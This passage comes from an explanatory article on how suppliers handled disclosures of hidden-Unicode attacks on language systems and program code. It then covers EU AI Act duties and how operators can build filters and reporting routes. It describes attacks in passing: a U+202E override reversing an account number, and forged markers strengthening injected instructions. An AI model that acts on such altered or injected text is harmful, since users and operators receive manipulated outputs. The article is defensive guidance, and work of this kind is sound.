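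Cleaning input still takes work. A translation service with a hundred languages has to test each rule in all of them, and a search company may have to rebuild a huge index. This work could more easily explain a delay or an incomplete repair than two years with almost no change.

The cultural explanation is that people who build operating systems expect to issue repairs quickly, while data scientists don't. But teams within the same company also responded differently, which complicates this explanation. Microsoft added warnings to Visual Studio Code, and its subsidiary GitHub also added warnings, but Microsoft's C# team made no commitment. Google improved its translator, but the team behind its Go programming language made no commitment. Two companies are too few to settle the matter, but their responses suggest that the outcome depended on which team received the report as well as on that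 team's profession.

People know that machine translation makes mistakes, so they may expect it to be less reliable and may take a wrong account number for another ordinary error. But a deliberate error is more dangerous than a random one, because an attacker can choose where it appears and keep trying until it is useful. A provider that measures only average translation quality will miss this difference.

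The Trojan Source website had 38,888 visitors in its first 48 hours, and Boucher says that newspapers and blogs gave far less coverage to the attacks on language systems. But many suppliers released their repairs on the day Trojan Source became public, so they must have prepared them before most of the coverage appeared. They may have acted because they expected publicity and had a fixed date to meet. Julia's developers weren't warned in advance and acted after publication, so publicity did help there.

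Unclear ownership is the best-supported explanation, although it also affected program code. A compiler team could blame the editor for displaying code misleadingly, and an editor team could blame the compiler for accepting it. Boucher describes similar confusion between security teams and machine-learning teams. In software development, however, several independent groups could each block the attack, so one refusal didn't leave everyone exposed. A translation company often controls the whole route from the text box to the model, which should make repair easier, but only if someone in the company is responsible for all of it.

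The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers handled the two disclosures differently.

| | Language systems | Program code |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers warned | 4 | 19 |
| Route | Contacts at the companies | Web forms, email, reporting platforms and a coordination centre |
| CVE numbers | None mentioned | 2 |
| Agreed date for publication | None mentioned | 1 November 2021 |
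| Known result by late 2023 | Partial repair by Google | Public changes to eleven products |

The two disclosures differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of machine learning, although the blog post calls them a "natural experiment". The researchers hadn't tried bug bounties for the language systems, because they assumed that companies would consider such faults out of scope. A shared deadline and a CVE number might have produced a better response from the translation companies too.

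### Faults that don't fit the reporting system

Other researchers had already noticed that machine-learning faults did not fit well into the usual reporting channels. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) contrasts security researchers, who normally warn a supplier before publishing, with machine-learning researchers, who may announce a new weakness in a paper without warning. If that weakness immediately received a CVE number and affected a widely used product, the supplier would have had no time to prepare a repair.

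*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) identifies only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems, CVE-2019-20634 and CVE-2023-29374. It argues that the existing system has little precedent for judging how serious such faults are, and proposes a process for model flaws like the one for software vulnerabilities.

Suppliers can't repair a fault they don't know about. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language systems, published from 2019 to 2024, and found that researchers in the field had not widely adopted coordinated disclosure, the practice of warning a supplier before publishing an attack. Some of the papers study openly available models or propose defences, so not every one had a supplier to warn. Still, a company that waits for researchers to contact it will probably miss some public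 attacks on its products, so someone should check new research for them.

### Repairs that would affect honest text

Providers are right to worry about blocking ordinary users. To help the researchers measure this risk for program code, GitHub searched more than a billion public contributions from January to mid-October 2021 for directional controls left unclosed inside comments or quoted text.

It found 7,444 suspicious contributions, which led to 2,096 different files. Of the results, 98.8% were false alarms, including harmless controls at the start of file names and badly formed text in languages that run from right to left. Boucher suspects that programming tools inserted most of them automatically.

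A filter can still be sensible if it only warns programmers. The search flagged fewer than one contribution in 130,000, so warnings would disturb very few of them. Automatic rejection would be harder to justify, because almost every rejection would affect someone innocent.

The same figures can't justify banning directional controls in a translator, because these characters are much more common in Arabic and Hebrew documents than in program code. Providers therefore have good reason to be careful about restricting them in those languages, but that is not a reason to accept a directional override in an English account number.

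The search also found a few files that used techniques similar to Trojan Source, including JavaScript made hard to read with directional controls. Two of the organisations that were privately warned had experimented with the attack in public before the agreed date. An embargo gives suppliers time, but they can't assume that everyone will keep the secret until it ends.

Changes to the Unicode standard could eventually spread better defences to many products. Boucher (2023) reports that Unicode had brought together experts to provide guidance and code for handling international text in programs. He expects this to be slow, because the guidance has to pass from the standard into programming languages and then individual tools.

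### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers such attacks only on systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 15* requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to "alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a description that fits a sentence with a hidden character.

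Article 15 requires technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it doesn't prescribe a filter or set a maximum failure rate. Providers must also declare accuracy figures in the system's instructions and keep its accuracy, robustness and security consistent throughout its life. A single test before launch would therefore be weak evidence of compliance.

Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends largely on its use. Translation, web search and comment moderation aren't high-risk simply because they process strangers' text. A system that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, and hidden text in a CV could change its decision. A company that uses the same language model to translate restaurant menus would probably have no duty under Article 15.

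These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| High-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

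The amended *Article 113* contains the first date, and *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives both. Orrick adds that an Annex III system on the market before the date that applies to it must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change is a substantial modification if it affects compliance and the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. Replacing the model could count as one. A provider that plans for filter updates in its original assessment should be able to make them without their counting as substantial modifications.

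The definitions also affect who is responsible for a fault. A "provider" is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A recruitment company can therefore be the provider of a system it sells even if another company made the language model inside it. It can't assume that the model's maker is solely responsible for protecting that system from altered text.

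The amended Act allows the Commission to limit duties under Article 15 for certain high-risk products where other EU law gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and duties.

Failure to comply can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*. For services outside the high-risk category, voluntary guidance on attacks against AI systems can supply useful terms for contracts and audits. Such guidance is published by the US standards agency NIST, the European standards body ETSI and OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security.

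### Naming an owner and a reporting route

An operator should make one person responsible for the difference between what people see and what the machine processes. This person needs authority over every route into the service, including uploaded files and tool results, and over the moderation check as well as the model. The security and machine-learning teams can do the work, but the responsible person decides when they disagree. The operator also needs a deputy for this role, because a serious report may arrive during a holiday.

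The public reporting page should list altered text as a valid subject and describe it in words that a first-line reviewer will recognise, such as "text that a person and the service read differently". If an outside company sorts the reports, its staff should pass anything unfamiliar to one of the operator's employees before closing it. This would have avoided much of the trouble in the Trojan Source disclosure.

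A web form or email system may also remove the hidden characters from a report, leaving the report without its evidence. The operator should accept files and ask for the code points, such as `U+202E, 4, 3, 2, 1`, along with a screenshot of what the reader saw.

### Setting a deadline and changing the filter

Researchers commonly give a supplier a fixed period to repair a fault, often 90 days, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). That is a sensible limit for a repair that requires a new model, but an operator can change a filter rule much faster. It might aim to confirm a report within three working days, block an attack on payment details within one more working day, and finish a tested repair for all languages within 30 days. These figures are suggestions, and a small operator may need different ones, but every operator should choose its own before a report arrives.

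Companies that sell products in China may have a much shorter legal deadline. The same paper says suppliers must report vulnerabilities in network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also forbid researchers from publishing details before a fix is available or sharing them with foreign organisations other than the supplier. An operator there should ask a lawyer whether a fault in a translation service is covered by these rules.

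To meet short deadlines, the filter has to be separate from the model. Its rules should sit in a configuration that the operator can change, test and reverse without retraining or replacing anything else. If someone reports that account 1234 became 4321, the repair could go like this:

1. The owner confirms that the text contains U+202E and checks whether other routes into the service accept it too.
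2. The team temporarily rejects directional overrides in payment messages and asks customers to retype them.
3. A programmer writes a narrower rule for ordinary text and adds the reported sentence to the altered test set.
4. The team tests the rule on both altered and ordinary text, including Arabic and Hebrew.
5. The service first records what the new rule would reject, without enforcing it.
6. If the false rejections are acceptable, the owner turns the rule on, clears cached results and tells the person who reported the fault.

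Boucher argues that defences for program code should be on by default and that turning them off should require a deliberate choice. The same principle suits a text filter. An operator can let a customer switch off a rule for a specialised task, such as studying malicious files, but should record who switched it off and for which text.

### Questions for a supplier

Operators that buy a model or a finished service can't inspect all of it, so they should get answers in writing before signing a contract.

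| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which characters do you remove, convert or reject? | "We sanitise input" could mean that the supplier removes only zero-width spaces |
| Do the programming interface and your own chat product apply the same rules? | A demonstration in the chat product may include a filter that developers don't get |
| Do you resolve directional controls, delete them or leave them in the text? | Deleting them can leave an account number reversed |
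| Is the defence in the model or in a separate filter? | A new model may not have the old model's resistance |
| Which form of Unicode normalisation do you use? | A hidden NFKC step could turn 10² into 102 |
| Can strangers' text produce reserved markers? | Forged markers can give an injected instruction more influence |
| Will you tell us before changing the model, tokeniser or filter? | The operator needs time to repeat its tests |
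| May we test with altered text, and may we publish what we find? | The contract might otherwise forbid the tests or keep a fault secret |
| Who receives reports, and how soon will they reply? | A general support desk may close an unfamiliar report |

The operator should ask for test results by language and by kind of alteration, not only an overall accuracy figure. It should also ask which faults the supplier refuses to fix. Anthropic and Google have both left some filtering of invisible instructions to others, as described earlier. If a supplier refuses clearly, the operator at least knows it needs to build its own filter.

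Suppliers may have good reasons to keep some details private, such as the exact rules of a spam filter, but they can still let the operator run agreed tests and see the results. If a supplier refuses, the operator can put its own filter in front of the service, but it can't reliably find out what the supplier does to the text afterwards.
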